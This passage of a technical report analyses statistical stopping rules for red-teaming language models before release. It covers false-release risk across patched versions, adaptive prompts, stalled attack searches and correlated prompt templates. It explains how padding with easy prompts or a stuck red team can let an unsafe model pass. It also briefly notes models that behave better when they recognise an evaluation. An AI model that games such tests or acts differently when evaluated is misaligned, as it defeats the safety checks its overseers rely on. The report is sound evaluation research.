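Only unsafe versions contribute to this risk. If the first five versions are unsafe and the sixth is safe, the probability of a false release is at most 23% with independent tests. Shorter tests also reduce the risk. A team that uses the even mixture and gives up on each version after 449 trials has a 1.1% chance of releasing a model whose failure rate is exactly 1%. Over twenty such versions, the chance of at least one false release is 20%, still four times the advertised 5%.

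### Keeping the error at 5% across versions

The simplest remedy is to split α over the versions. A team that will test at most twenty versions can give each one a twentieth of the 5%, or 0.25%, by requiring evidence of 400 instead of 20. With the even mixture, a clean run then takes 804 trials instead of 449. For a model at half the tolerance and a bet at q = 0.5%, the average number of trials doubles from about 1,940 to about 3,880, because ln 400 is twice ln 20. The method works even if the tests aren't independent.

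A team that doesn't know how many versions it will need can give each version a smaller share than the last, such as α/(j(j + 1)) for version j. The total of these shares stays below α however many versions there are.

| Version | Allowed false release probability | Evidence needed | Clean trials, even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 535 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 666 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 600 | 850 |
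| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 995 |
| 20 | 0.012% | 8,400 | 1,142 |

This schedule requires fewer clean trials than an equal split for the first three versions, and more from the fifth onwards. The number of clean trials grows slowly in both cases because it depends mainly on the logarithm of the evidence needed.

Another remedy is to keep one evidence account across all versions and carry the balance forward after each patch. If every version so far has been unsafe, the account has no expected growth and reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. But reaching 20 shows only that at least one version was safe, and this may not be the current one. Suppose a safe version builds the evidence up to 15, and then a patch meant to make the model more helpful raises its harm rate to exactly 1%. With a bet at q = 0.5%, the new version still reaches 20 about 75% of the time.

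The account is therefore valid for releasing the current version only if a patch can never turn a safe model into an unsafe one. This is a strong assumption about language models, and a team's intention to improve the model doesn't justify it. The account can also increase the number of trials needed. If the first version produces 5 harmful outputs in 100 trials, the evidence falls to 0.05. The next version needs 1,188 clean trials to reach 20, compared with 595 from a fresh start.

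A weighted sum removes most of this second problem. Zhou and colleagues start a new bet at each possible changepoint, give the bets weights fixed in advance that add up to 1, and sum the results. They designed this for auditors who need several attempts to find a weak spot. For patches, the team would start a new bet with each version, so a bad early version would shrink only the bets already running. If each weight is one-twentieth, the sum reaches 20 by the time the current version's own evidence reaches 400, so it is never slower than the equal split. But it still needs the assumption that patches never make a safe model unsafe. If that assumption is doubtful, splitting α is the better choice.

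A team can keep the number of versions small by separating exploration from certification. It can attack and patch development versions as often as it likes without using any of its α, then freeze a candidate and run a formal test with fresh trials. Only formal tests count toward the number of versions. The exploratory trials don't count as evidence for release, even if they find no failures.

Pre-registration supports all of these remedies. Before the first formal trial, the team records the tolerance, the definition of harm, the bet, the exclusion rules, the categories and the share of α for each version. An outsider can then check that the team didn't choose these things after seeing the results. The thresholds stay the same. Kaur compares this to medicine, where early drug approvals treated the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide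 led to the modern requirement for pre-registered trials large enough to detect the effects in question.

The record should also include the instructions given to the attackers. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks, varying the instructions but keeping the attacking model and its method fixed. Attack success was higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. A team that rewrites its instructions between versions may therefore see a drop in the harm rate that the patch didn't cause. Pre-registration also makes testing less flexible, because a team that discovers an unexpected kind of harm has to write a new protocol and start a new test before it can certify anything about that harm.

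### How red-team exercises end

Real red-team exercises end in many ways. Of the nine manual exercises that Feffer and colleagues sort by duration, two took less than an hour, four took hours or days, and three took weeks. Other exercises run for the length of a competition or bounty. The UK AI Security Institute's tool for Bayesian evaluations has an explicit stopping rule, but it is based on precision and doesn't limit false releases.

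A public bug bounty for Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media's report on the system card. It produced no universal jailbreaks (methods that defeat the safeguards generally), but it did produce two that worked only for specific, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. The firm 10a Labs tried for 20 hours to create ransomware with an older model, Opus 4.8, running behind Fable's safeguards, but failed. An unnamed partner tested the final launch version and found that it didn't comply with any single-turn requests related to cyberattacks.

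Any of these endings would be harmless under the three-step argument, but the results are hard to connect to a release condition. Bounty hunters build on earlier attempts, and a single jailbreak can produce many harmful outputs, so the public bounty's attempts can't be treated as independent trials. If they had been 100,000 independent trials with two harmful outputs, the even mixture would have allowed release at a tolerance of 0.01%. The 10a Labs effort and the partner's test also covered different systems, so adding up their clean results would carry evidence across versions. Attempts and hours only measure effort, so a reader would also need the tolerance, the rule for counting a success, and the number of versions the developer tested before launch to calculate a false release probability.

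People can disagree about what counts as a success. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. When Anthropic later redeployed the model, it published an early draft of a framework for rating jailbreak severity. Such a framework would be most useful before testing starts, when nobody knows which definition will favour release. Redeployment is also a release decision, so if the model or its safeguards have changed, it needs its own evidence and its own share of α.

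### Experiments with language-model systems

Researchers have tested anytime-valid stopping on language-model systems, but in these experiments the system decides whether to release an output or certify an answer, not whether to release a whole model.

An experiment by Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, comes closest to a release decision. They study workflows in which a model writes a program, an automatic checker scores it, and the model tries again. A wrong program can pass the checker's tests, and every new attempt is another chance for this to happen. Cho and Sun call a task infeasible if the workflow can't produce a reliable solution, and they aim to keep the probability of releasing anything on such a task at or below α.

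Their method first collects wrong programs that nevertheless scored well. It then compares each new score with this pool. If n programs are in the pool and r of them scored at least as high as the new one, the p-value is

(1 + r)/(n + 1).

A betting function turns each p-value into a factor, which is above 1 when the p-value is small. The running product of these factors measures the evidence, and the workflow releases its current program when the product reaches 1/α.

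Cho and Sun tested the method on Python problems from the MBPP+ benchmark, using a small coding model that made ten attempts at each problem. They used 30 tests for the checker and another 70 hidden tests to determine whether a program was really correct. Of the problems set aside for evaluation, 148 had at least one correct attempt and 30 had none.

| Rule | Released on the 30 infeasible tasks | Released on the 148 feasible tasks | Released programs that were wrong, feasible tasks |
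|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence rule, α = 10% | 0% | 77% | 0% |
| Evidence rule, α = 5% | 0% | 74% | 0.9% |
| Stop when the score is high and stable | 23% | 93% | 2.9% |
| Stop when the model seems confident | 77% | 78% | 12% |

At α = 10%, the evidence rule released on the sixth attempt on average, while the other two rules in the table released on the second or third. It had to accumulate evidence across attempts because 24 of the 170 wrong programs in the pool had perfect scores, so even a perfect score gave a p-value of 0.146. A rule that required a single p-value of 0.10 or less never released anything.

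None of the 30 infeasible tasks led to a false release, so the 95% upper limit on the false release rate is 9.5%. That barely supports the 10% target and can't confirm the 5% target.

One of the examples also shows a gap in the guarantee. On a pattern-matching task, all ten programs were wrong, but each passed 29 of the checker's 30 tests. The evidence grew by about 18.5% with every attempt and ended at 5.5, below the required 10. At that pace it would have reached 10 on the fourteenth attempt, so only the ten-attempt limit prevented a false release. The guarantee assumes that, whatever has happened so far, the next score on an infeasible task is no more likely to be high than a random score from the pool. A workflow that keeps producing near-copies of the same wrong program violates this assumption, and the crossing bound fails.

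Cho and Sun also distinguish the probability of release on an infeasible task from the share of released outputs that are wrong. The same distinction applies to models. Suppose 90 of 100 candidate models are unsafe and each passes 5% of the time, while the 10 safe ones each pass half the time. On average, 4.5 unsafe models and 5 safe ones pass, so about 47% of the released models are unsafe. The 5% guarantee still holds, because it limits how often unsafe models pass. The share of released models that are unsafe also depends on how many unsafe candidates the developer submits.

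*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential evidence to stop AI agents that are heading for a wrong answer. After each step, a verifier scores the agent's work. The method learns from past runs how the scores of successful and unsuccessful runs differ, and stops a run when its scores look sufficiently like those of a failure. Its null hypothesis is that the final output will be correct, so α limits false alarms, where the method stops a run that would have succeeded. To limit false releases instead, a user would have to swap the two hypotheses, which the researchers say is possible.

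In tests with three agents on six sets of maths and question-answering problems, the method always kept the false alarm rate below the target. On the question-answering set HotpotQA, with a target of 40%, it caught 78% of failing runs and raised false alarms in 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but raised false alarms in 60% of successful ones. The method saved a modest number of tokens. On the MATH problems, the agent used 84% of the original tokens, but its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. With the raw scores, it used more than 98% of the tokens for a similar accuracy.

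The experiment also shows why a threshold of 1/α isn't always enough. Ville's inequality requires the true ratio of the scores' probabilities under the two hypotheses, but Sadhuka and colleagues had to estimate this ratio from data. A variant of the 1/α rule exceeded its false alarm target on some problem sets. Their own method sets the threshold using a separate sample of successful runs. With their settings, a 5% target would require at least 116 such runs. A red team that bets on a yes-or-no harm rate doesn't have to estimate the ratio, because it can calculate it exactly from q and p0.

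*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) covers a model that answers the same question many times. Its method certifies that an answer chosen in advance is the model's most common one. The method splits the error probability equally among the comparison with the runner-up, the estimate of how common the chosen answer is, and answers that haven't appeared yet. With a 5% error limit, the evidence against the runner-up must therefore reach 60 instead of 20.

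The test for false certification was whether the method would certify the runner-up. The highest rate across all methods, problems and sample sizes was 5.2%, within simulation error of the 5% target. On a set of emergency-room questions, one model's most common answer was certified at least 98% of the time, after about 12 samples on average. A fixed-sample method with a correction for multiple comparisons certified it only 11% of the time, even with 256 samples or more.

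The certificate does not show whether the answer is correct, and a model that consistently gives the same wrong triage advice would get one quickly. The user also has to name the answer before seeing any samples. Ota and colleagues explain that certifying whichever answer is leading would need a further correction, and they do not establish whether the method would stay as fast.

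## Inputs chosen in the light of earlier results

A red team usually chooses its prompts based on the model's earlier responses rather than drawing them from a fixed source. For example, it might ask for something harmful, get a refusal, rewrite the request as fiction, get half an answer, and push further in that direction. Each prompt then has its own probability of eliciting harm, so no single harm rate p describes the run.

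The *conditional harm rate* of trial t, p_t, is the probability of a harmful output on that trial, given all earlier results and the way the team chooses the next input. A bet against "unsafe" still works when p_t varies from trial to trial, and it needs no higher threshold, but a release then supports a different claim than it would if p_t were constant.

### If every prompt is risky enough

On trial t, a bet at q multiplies the evidence by f(p_t) on average, whatever happened in earlier trials, and f is at most 1 for every rate at or above p0. So if every conditional harm rate is at least p0, the evidence has no expected growth, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This holds even if the attacker watches the evidence and picks prompts to push it up. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) describes a similar setting as a game in which a player called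 Reality sets the probability of each outcome after seeing the whole history, and the bounds hold however Reality plays.

Rejecting the hypothesis that every conditional rate is at least 1% lets us conclude only that at least one conditional rate was below 1%. A single harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, would make that true, so a rejection doesn't justify releasing a model.

### A bound on the running average

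The same bet also supports a more useful claim, about the average of the conditional harm rates so far:

p̄_n = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n)/n.

Let Y_t be 1 if trial t is harmful and 0 if not, so that X_n is still the total number of harmful outputs. Pick any λ above 0. The quantity exp(−λY_t) is 1 after a harmless output and e^(−λ) after a harmful one, so its expected value, given the past, is

1 − p_t(1 − e^(−λ)).

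Dividing exp(−λY_t) by this expected value gives a factor that averages exactly 1. The product of these factors is therefore a test martingale, whatever the rates are:

L_n = exp(−λX_n) / Π (1 − p_t(1 − e^(−λ))), with the product over t = 1 to n.

Nobody can compute L_n, because nobody knows the p_t. But the function ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−λ))) is concave in p, meaning that its graph bends downwards, so its average over p_1 to p_n is at most its value at p̄_n. In terms of the product,

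Π (1 − p_t(1 − e^(−λ))) ≤ (1 − p̄_n(1 − e^(−λ)))^n.

If p̄_n is at least p0, the right-hand side is at most (1 − p0(1 − e^(−λ)))^n. Putting this larger number in the denominator of L_n makes the fraction smaller:

exp(−λX_n) / (1 − p0(1 − e^(−λ)))^n ≤ L_n.

The team can compute the left-hand side. In fact it already has, because setting e^(−λ) = q(1 − p0)/(p0(1 − q)) turns it into M_n, the evidence from the ordinary bet at q. So M_n can't exceed L_n at any trial where the running average is at or above the tolerance, and Ville's inequality for L_n gives

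P(M_n ≥ 1/α for some n with p̄_n ≥ p0) ≤ α.

Because of the concavity, varying the rates around a fixed average makes a clean run slightly less likely, so calculating with the average rate errs on the safe side. For example, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99^300, or 4.90%, at a steady rate of 1%, but 0.98^150, or 4.83%, if the rates alternate between 0 and 2%.

Averaging the inequality over many values of q extends it to mixtures with fixed weights. With the even mixture from 0 to 1%, the rule still allows release after 449 clean trials, and the same 5% guarantee now applies to the claim that the running average is below 1%. Howard and colleagues construct their confidence sequences for this average and assume neither independence nor a common mean. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* does the same for any outcomes between 0 and 1, so it would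 suit a team that grades harm on a scale.

With a constant harm rate, the team could choose a new q before each trial, but when the rate changes, doing so can invalidate the claim about the average. Suppose the prompts alternate between a hard kind that fails 5% of the time and an easy kind that never fails. The team sets q = p0 before each hard prompt, so the evidence stays the same whatever the outcome, and q = 0 before each easy one. After 598 trials, 299 of them easy, the evidence is certain to have passed 20, although the average harm rate is 2.5%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, assume a constant conditional mean for this kind of flexible betting. *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (2022) points out that, when the mean changes, such methods cover only a weighted average whose weights depend on the data.

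The bound is also informative only if the trials involve randomness. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt has a harm rate of exactly 0 or 1 on each prompt. If the team conditions on the exact prompt it sends, p̄_n is then the proportion of harmful outputs it has already seen, and the theorem adds nothing. To learn more, the team needs randomness, such as from sampling the model's answers or drawing prompts at random from a wider set.

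### What carries over from Lai

Lai's 1976 confidence sequences for yes-or-no data are mixtures of bets with fixed weights, so they remain valid for the running average. The proofs of his 1988 theorems, however, depend on the assumption of independent draws from a single distribution. If each prompt has its own rate, there is no single distance Δ from the tolerance to provide the protection, no single true rate from which to start the change of measure, and no single unknown rate for the prior in the Bayes risk to describe.

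The falling boundary may still perform well against adaptive prompts, but the 1988 papers don't guarantee it. The rising GLR boundary of Shin and colleagues has stronger theoretical support here, because its proof replaces each crossing with a crossing by one fixed bet per slice, and the inequality above covers every such bet.

### An average can hide an open door

Suppose a team sends 300 prompts from an attack family that works 5% of the time, followed by 2,700 easy prompts that never work. The average conditional harm rate is

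(300 × 5% + 2,700 × 0%)/3,000 = 0.5%,

which is half the tolerance. If the attacks produce the expected 15 harmful outputs, a bet at q = 0.5% has evidence of only about 0.0001 after the first 300 trials. But 2,374 clean easy prompts bring it back up to 20, and by trial 3,000 it stands at about 104.

The team releases the model, and the release is correct by the team's definition because the average is below 1%. But anyone who knows the attack family and makes independent attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 tries. The 5% guarantee limits how often the team is wrong about the average harm rate of the prompts it sent. A different team, or the same team on another day, would have sent different prompts with a different average.

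This kind of padding isn't always dishonest. A team that finds a weakness may well move on to look for others, and its later failures then dilute its earlier success. As with harm categories, the team can require each attack family to reach 20 on its own evidence, counting only trials made after the team discovered that family. This still provides no evidence about families the team never discovers.

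### The defence that red-teaming is harder than real use

Red teams often reply that they are trying to elicit harmful outputs and most users are not, so their prompts should be more dangerous than those the model will receive after release. A model that passes red-teaming should then do even better in deployment, and any error in the evaluation should overstate the risk.

The argument is valid if every conditional harm rate p_t is at least the deployment rate. Suppose the deployment rate is at or above the tolerance, so that release would be a mistake. Then every p_t is also at or above the tolerance, and the evidence reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. For a fixed bet or a fixed mixture, a slightly weaker premise is enough: individual prompts may be harmless as long as the running average of the p_t is at least the deployment rate whenever the team might release.

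*CART* (2026) gives the premise some support. It presents an automated red-teaming system that uses earlier findings to decide where to look next, and reports a higher failure rate than static testing for every model with a baseline for comparison. But this doesn't show that the system's failure rate is higher than the rate in deployment, and the result is for a search that is going well, so it may not hold once a search has stalled.

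The argument fails when the search stalls. If a model has a deployment harm rate of 2%, but the red team keeps rewording one attack that the model always refuses, every conditional rate is zero. The even mixture then reaches 20 at trial 449 with certainty, so the probability of releasing this unsafe model is 100%, not 5%. Harmful outputs found before the search stalled only delay the release. With a bet at q = 0.5%, each one takes about 138 further refusals to offset, and a stuck team can produce any number of refusals.

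A red team's success rate may not show that its attacks are becoming less varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one language model to attack another, rewarding it only for success, while training the defender to refuse attacks that had worked. Tava measured diversity as the average distance between vector embeddings of attacks aimed at the same harmful behaviour. After 24 updates, three separately trained attackers had lost 37%, 39% and 37% of their original diversity. Over the same period, their success rate against the defender as it was before this training rose by between 58 and 81 percentage points.

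These attackers were succeeding more than ever, so they are not an example of a stuck team. The danger comes later, if the developer blocks the attacks they use most and they have little else to try. The loss of diversity was also uneven. Two of the three attackers became more varied at first, one of them by 66%, and none met the criterion for a clear loss at the scheduled checks after four and eight rounds of training. Tava ended training at round 12, partly for budget reasons, after seeing interim results that met the diversity threshold in all three runs. The paper calls its confidence intervals nominal because they don't account for the decision to stop.

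A team can also be weak without being stuck. A model may refuse crude requests for a bomb recipe but answer a chemistry student's innocent-sounding question. The team's prompts then look more hostile than those in real use but have a lower harm rate. The defence relies on a belief about the red team's skill instead of a measurement of the deployment rate. Clean results can't confirm that belief, because they could come from either a safe model or an unskilled team.

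### Sampling with known probabilities

A team can drop the assumption about its own skill if it fixes a target population of prompts and records the probability of selecting each one. It can then select dangerous-looking prompts more often and correct for this by reweighting the results.

Let the population contain N prompts, where prompt i has harm rate h_i, and let the target be the plain average h̄ of these rates. On trial t, the team selects prompt i with probability π_t(i), which may depend on all earlier results but must be above zero for every prompt that can cause harm. If the output is harmful, it counts not as 1 but as 1/(N·π_t(i)). The expected count is

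Σ π_t(i) × h_i / (N·π_t(i)) = (1/N) × Σ h_i = h̄,

whatever the selection probabilities were. Write W_t for the weighted outcome. The evidence against "h̄ is at least p0" is then

M_n = Π (1 + λ_t(p0 − W_t)), with the product over t = 1 to n,

where λ_t is the size of the bet. It must be at least 0 and at most 1/(w − p0), where w is the largest possible weight, so that no factor can be negative. The average factor is 1 + λ_t(p0 − h̄), which is at most 1 if h̄ is at or above p0. Because h̄ never changes, the team may once more vary its bets from trial to trial.

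Suppose again that 300 attack prompts work 5% of the time and 2,700 easy ones never work, but now treat these prompts as a fixed population, with a harm rate of 0.5%. The team picks an attack prompt half the time. Each harmful output from an attack prompt counts as 0.2, and one from an easy prompt would count as 1.8. With the largest permitted bet, the model passes after about 1,140 trials on average, compared with about 1,940 if the team samples all prompts equally and bets at q = 0.5%. A harmful output from an easy prompt would wipe out this largest bet, so a careful team would bet slightly less. Attacking harder no longer changes the quantity the team is measuring, whereas padding with easy prompts does.

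Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) use the method to reduce labelling in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*. Items arrive in a random stream, such as user prompts with a language model's answers. For each one, the system decides with a known probability q_t whether to request an expert's verdict. A verdict of harm counts as 1/q_t, and an item without a verdict counts as zero. The aim is to set a cutoff for a safety classifier, or some similar control, so that the risk stays below a limit at all times. The system can also subtract a prediction of each item's risk and correct for the difference whenever it gets a verdict. Bad predictions make the evidence accumulate more slowly but don't invalidate it.

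Xu and colleagues tested this with a risk limit of 10%, an error probability of 5%, and labels on 30% of items. Every labelling policy stayed within the 5% error limit, both in 100 simulated runs of 2,500 labels each and on ImageNet images with 3,000 labels per run. Policies that requested labels where the model was unsure got closer to the best safe cutoff than policies that labelled everything or labelled at random.

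The labelling probability needs a minimum, which increases the number of items required when harm is rare. At a tolerance of 1% and a minimum of 10%, even the largest permitted bet needs 2,995 clean items instead of 299. If the team labels each item with 10% probability, it still labels about 300 items, so random labelling doesn't reduce the work. To label fewer, the team has to know which items are likely to be harmful. The method also assumes that items are independent draws from one unchanging source, which suits a stream of user traffic better than a conversation with an attacker.

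With a fixed set of test questions, the evaluator can choose which to ask next. *CELEUS* (2026) combines this choice with a cheap surrogate score for every question, such as a smaller model's guess at whether the answer will be wrong. On trial t, the method computes

Ŝ_t = (known losses + surrogate scores of the remaining questions)/N + (loss_i − surrogate_i)/(N·π_t(i)),

where i is the question just asked. The first part fills the gaps in the data with guesses, and the second corrects the guesses without bias. Given the past, the expected value of Ŝ_t is exactly the average loss over the whole set. Each remaining question must keep at least 40% of the probability it would have under equal sampling, and the ideal rule selects questions in proportion to the error in their surrogate scores.

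The table gives the median number of labels needed for an interval 5 percentage points wide. Its benchmarks measure ordinary accuracy, not harm.

| Benchmark | Questions in the set | Equal sampling, no surrogate | CELEUS | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News (topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |

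Cer-Eval, an earlier method, groups the questions using the same answers from which it computes its intervals. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, its nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time when testing stopped. Intervals from the methods based on e-processes missed it 2.1% to 3.0% of the time.

A 1% tolerance would be much harder to meet. CELEUS widens its interval to extend the result from the question set to the population the questions came from, and the amount it adds depends only on the size of the set. With the settings in these experiments, it adds 0.57 percentage points for SST-2, more than half the tolerance. For a set of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, it would add 6.5 points. The set would need about 22,000 prompts to bring this correction alone down to one point. A team that only needs a claim about the fixed set can leave the correction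 out.

Choosing questions based on predicted results can also work less well than sampling them with equal probability. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the records of older models to predict which questions a new model will get right, and choose questions accordingly. In their betting method, the largest safe bet depends on the lowest selection probability of any question. If that probability is a hundredth of what equal sampling would give, the largest bet against a low rate is also about a hundred times smaller. In simulations with 500 questions, the rule designed to make evidence grow fastest did much worse with this method than equal sampling, even when it was given the true probability of a correct answer to each question. Equal sampling was competitive in every setting they tried.

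For red-teaming, the main obstacle is that the probability of choosing each attack must be known. A team working from a written list of attacks can supply these probabilities, but a person improvising a jailbreak can't say how likely they were to write that exact prompt. An attacking language model does assign a probability to each prompt it writes, but the weights would be ratios of two such probabilities, and these ratios could vary enormously for long prompts. Weighting also can't account for attacks outside the population.

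### Two hypotheses about an audit

Zhou and colleagues give up on the average altogether. In their framework, an auditor picks a group of inputs on each trial, in any way it likes, and draws a random input from that group. A *failure mode* is a group that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and on which the system's average score V is below a target g. In these terms, the two opposed nulls are:

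- The model's null, "no failure mode exists": V(S) ≥ g for every group S with a share of at least ε.
- The auditor's null, "this auditor will find one": from some trial no later than the budget m onwards, V(S_t) < g for every group S_t that the auditor picks.

For the model's null, the simplest e-process multiplies likelihood ratios that compare a score δ below the target with the target itself. With a target of 85% and an alternative of 75%, a wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 0.25/0.15 = 1.67 and a right one by 0.75/0.85 = 0.88. Six wrong answers in a row raise the evidence above 20. If no failure mode exists, the average factor is at most 1 whichever group the auditor picks. This is the earlier argument about every conditional rate with the direction reversed. Its weak conclusion is enough for the auditor here, because one failing group is already a fault.

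The auditor can also learn the size of the bet from earlier results. This does not invalidate the test, because the null hypothesis covers every group rather than an average. Zhou and colleagues call this version LR-UI. Combining it with their weighted sum of bets started at different trials gives SR-LR-UI.

Certifying a pass is harder, because no valid test can do it before trial m with probability above α. The proof compares two audits that pick the same groups up to some trial before m. After that trial, the auditor finds a failure mode and stays with it in the first audit, but never does so in the second. The results up to that trial have the same distribution in both audits, so a test that passes the second by then with probability above α would also wrongly pass the first with probability above α.

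The test of the auditor's null therefore starts at trial m, and this time the bet is on a score above the target. With a bet on 95% against a target of 85%, each right answer multiplies the evidence by 1.12, so the evidence reaches 20 after 27 right answers in a row. With a budget of 40, the earliest possible pass is at trial 66. The audit can run both tests at the full 5% level because the two nulls can't both be true.

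A pass rejects the claim that every group picked from trial m onwards was failing, so it shows only that at least one of them met the target. To conclude that the system has no failure mode, Zhou and colleagues need the auditor to be *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the auditor's choices eventually settle on groups that score below the target. They prove that, for such an auditor, the two nulls become exact opposites as m goes to infinity. Random sampling combined with a good learning algorithm can meet this condition, as can some multi-armed bandit algorithms. But consistency is a property in the limit, and guarantees little about what an auditor will have found after 40 trials.

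### Strong and weak auditors

Zhou and colleagues first tested the framework on 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. The target accuracy was 85%, a failure mode had to cover at least 5% of inputs, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. They gave the system a weakness in chemistry, where its accuracy was 25% to 40% in the worst case and 60% to 77% in the mildest, and ran each setting 100 times. An auditor given the location of the weakness could expose it in as few as 15 to 25 questions. Among auditors that had to search for it, the one using SR-LR-UI found it most often.

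Two weaker auditors followed plans fixed in advance. One sampled evenly across the known subject groups, and the other relied on a model trained beforehand on 30 extra answers. Both had little power to find the weakness and often passed the flawed system. These passes were statistically correct, because these auditors were not going to find the failure and the test correctly rejected the null hypothesis that they would. But a reader who took such a pass as proof of a sound system would be misled. When the system had no weakness, all the auditors passed it at high rates, but the better searchers needed many more questions because they kept finding the groups with the lowest scores.

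The second experiment audited a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. Human annotators had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time, above the target of 83%, but 11 of the 28 categories fell below the target, the worst at 58%. A test of the average would have missed these categories, as it would have missed the attack family among the easy prompts. The adaptive auditor saw only the text, not the accuracy of each category, but learned to sample the weak categories more often (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency was −0.84). Over 40 repeated audits of up to 400 comparisons each, SR-LR-UI again detected the problem more often and faster than any alternative except an auditor told in advance which categories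 were weak.

Both systems had weaknesses that were common and large. A jailbreak that works on one prompt in a thousand wouldn't count as a failure mode at ε = 5%, and lowering ε enough to include it would make the search far longer. Red teams also usually write their prompts instead of drawing them from real traffic. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result then applies to the prompts the generator produces, and that a failure found this way may be rarer than ε in real use.

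### A campaign as one trial

Kaur uses a different method to make a claim about the whole red team. She counts *campaigns*, each one complete run of an adaptive red-teaming procedure. A repeat must use a different operator or random seed and share nothing with the first.

The value of a failed campaign depends on two probabilities: q1, the chance that the campaign breaks an unsafe model, and q0, the chance that it breaks an acceptably safe one. In bits, where each bit doubles the odds that the model is safe, a failed campaign provides

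log2[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)].

With q1 = 90% and q0 = 10%, a failed campaign provides log2(9), or 3.17 bits. If the unsafe model's harm rate were 0.1% and the safe model's 0.05%, a fixed set of prompts would need roughly 4,400 clean results to provide as much. With q1 = 90% and q0 = 85%, a failed campaign provides 0.58 bits, and five provide 2.92, which is still less than one failed campaign at the first pair of rates. Kaur chose these rates for illustration and didn't measure them on any real procedure.

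The table works out what happens if a developer releases a model after two independent campaigns have both failed.

| Success against unsafe model | Success against safe model | Unsafe model passes | Safe model passes | Odds of "safe" multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 81% | 81 |
| 90% | 85% | 1% | 2.25% | 2.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 1% | 1% | 1 |

The false release probability is 1% in every row because it depends only on how well the campaign does against unsafe models. In the last row, a pass provides no evidence about whether the model is safe, because safe and unsafe models pass equally rarely. This is why Kaur objects to reporting attack success alone. The release rule's low α doesn't by itself make a pass informative.

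The martingale bound can use all hundred prompts in an adaptive campaign because it covers the average harm rate of the prompts actually sent. Estimating how often a new campaign would break the model requires counting each campaign as one trial. Suppose an expert has a 50% chance, in each campaign, of thinking of a jailbreak that works, and otherwise gets only refusals. If the expert finds no jailbreak, 449 refusals bring the even mixture to 20, which supports the true claim that the average harm rate of those 449 prompts was below 1%. But a second campaign would still have a 50% chance of breaking the model, however many more prompts the first had included. It takes five failed campaigns to push the probability of passing such a model below 5%, since 0.5^4 is 6.25% and 0.5^5 is 3.1%.

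A developer who wants to know whether the next attacker will succeed needs the campaign count, so q1 is the critical number. Kaur says that evaluators should measure it with a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories often build such models, she writes, but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. The measurement is expensive, because showing with 95% confidence that q1 is at least 90% would take 29 campaigns against the reference model, all successful. Even then, the measured q1 will be too high if the model under test behaves better when it recognizes an evaluation and the reference model doesn't. A failed campaign will then be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

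## Correlated trials and unreliable scoring

A fixed list of prompts can also contain fewer independent trials than prompts. Kaur notes that benchmark builders generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, and prompts from one family tend to succeed or fail together.

### Thirty templates, three hundred prompts

Suppose 1% of prompt templates always produce a harmful output and the rest never do. A team draws 30 templates at random and writes ten prompts from each. Any one of the 300 prompts has a 1% chance of succeeding, so the model sits exactly at the tolerance. With independent trials, a clean result would have probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and the team would count it as a pass at the 5% level. But the result is clean whenever all 30 templates are harmless, and the probability of that is

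0.99^30 = 0.74.

An anytime-valid boundary doesn't help. The even mixture of bets from 0 to 1% needs 449 clean trials. 45 templates can supply that many, and the model passes all 45 with probability 0.99^45, or 64%.

The premise that every prompt's conditional harm rate is at least p0 fails here. The first prompt from a new template has a 1% chance of causing harm, but once it has produced a harmless output, the other nine prompts from that template have no chance of causing harm. The conditional rates in a clean run therefore average 0.1%. The evidence correctly shows that this average is below the tolerance, but a prompt from a new template still has a 1% chance of causing harm.

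### Correcting for the correlation

The safest remedy is to count templates as trials. The team can send one prompt from each of 299 templates. If it sends ten from each, it can treat the proportion of the ten that cause harm as a single outcome between 0 and 1, and bet on that proportion as it would on a weighted outcome. A clean run still needs at least 299 templates, because in the all-or-nothing case extra prompts from a harmless template add no evidence.

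*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) takes a similar approach to online experiments, where one user may contribute many outcomes. The method updates the evidence only when a cluster is complete and assumes no particular pattern of correlation within it. However, the general version is valid only in the limit of many clusters and estimates the variance from the data. In a run with no harmful outputs, that estimate is zero, so a red team is better off with the bounded bet.

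If templates are less extreme than all-or-nothing, the team can get some credit for sibling prompts by modelling the correlation. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between templates. It is 0 if templates don't matter and 1 in the example above. The beta-binomial model gives each template its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p. The chance that m prompts from one template are all harmless is then

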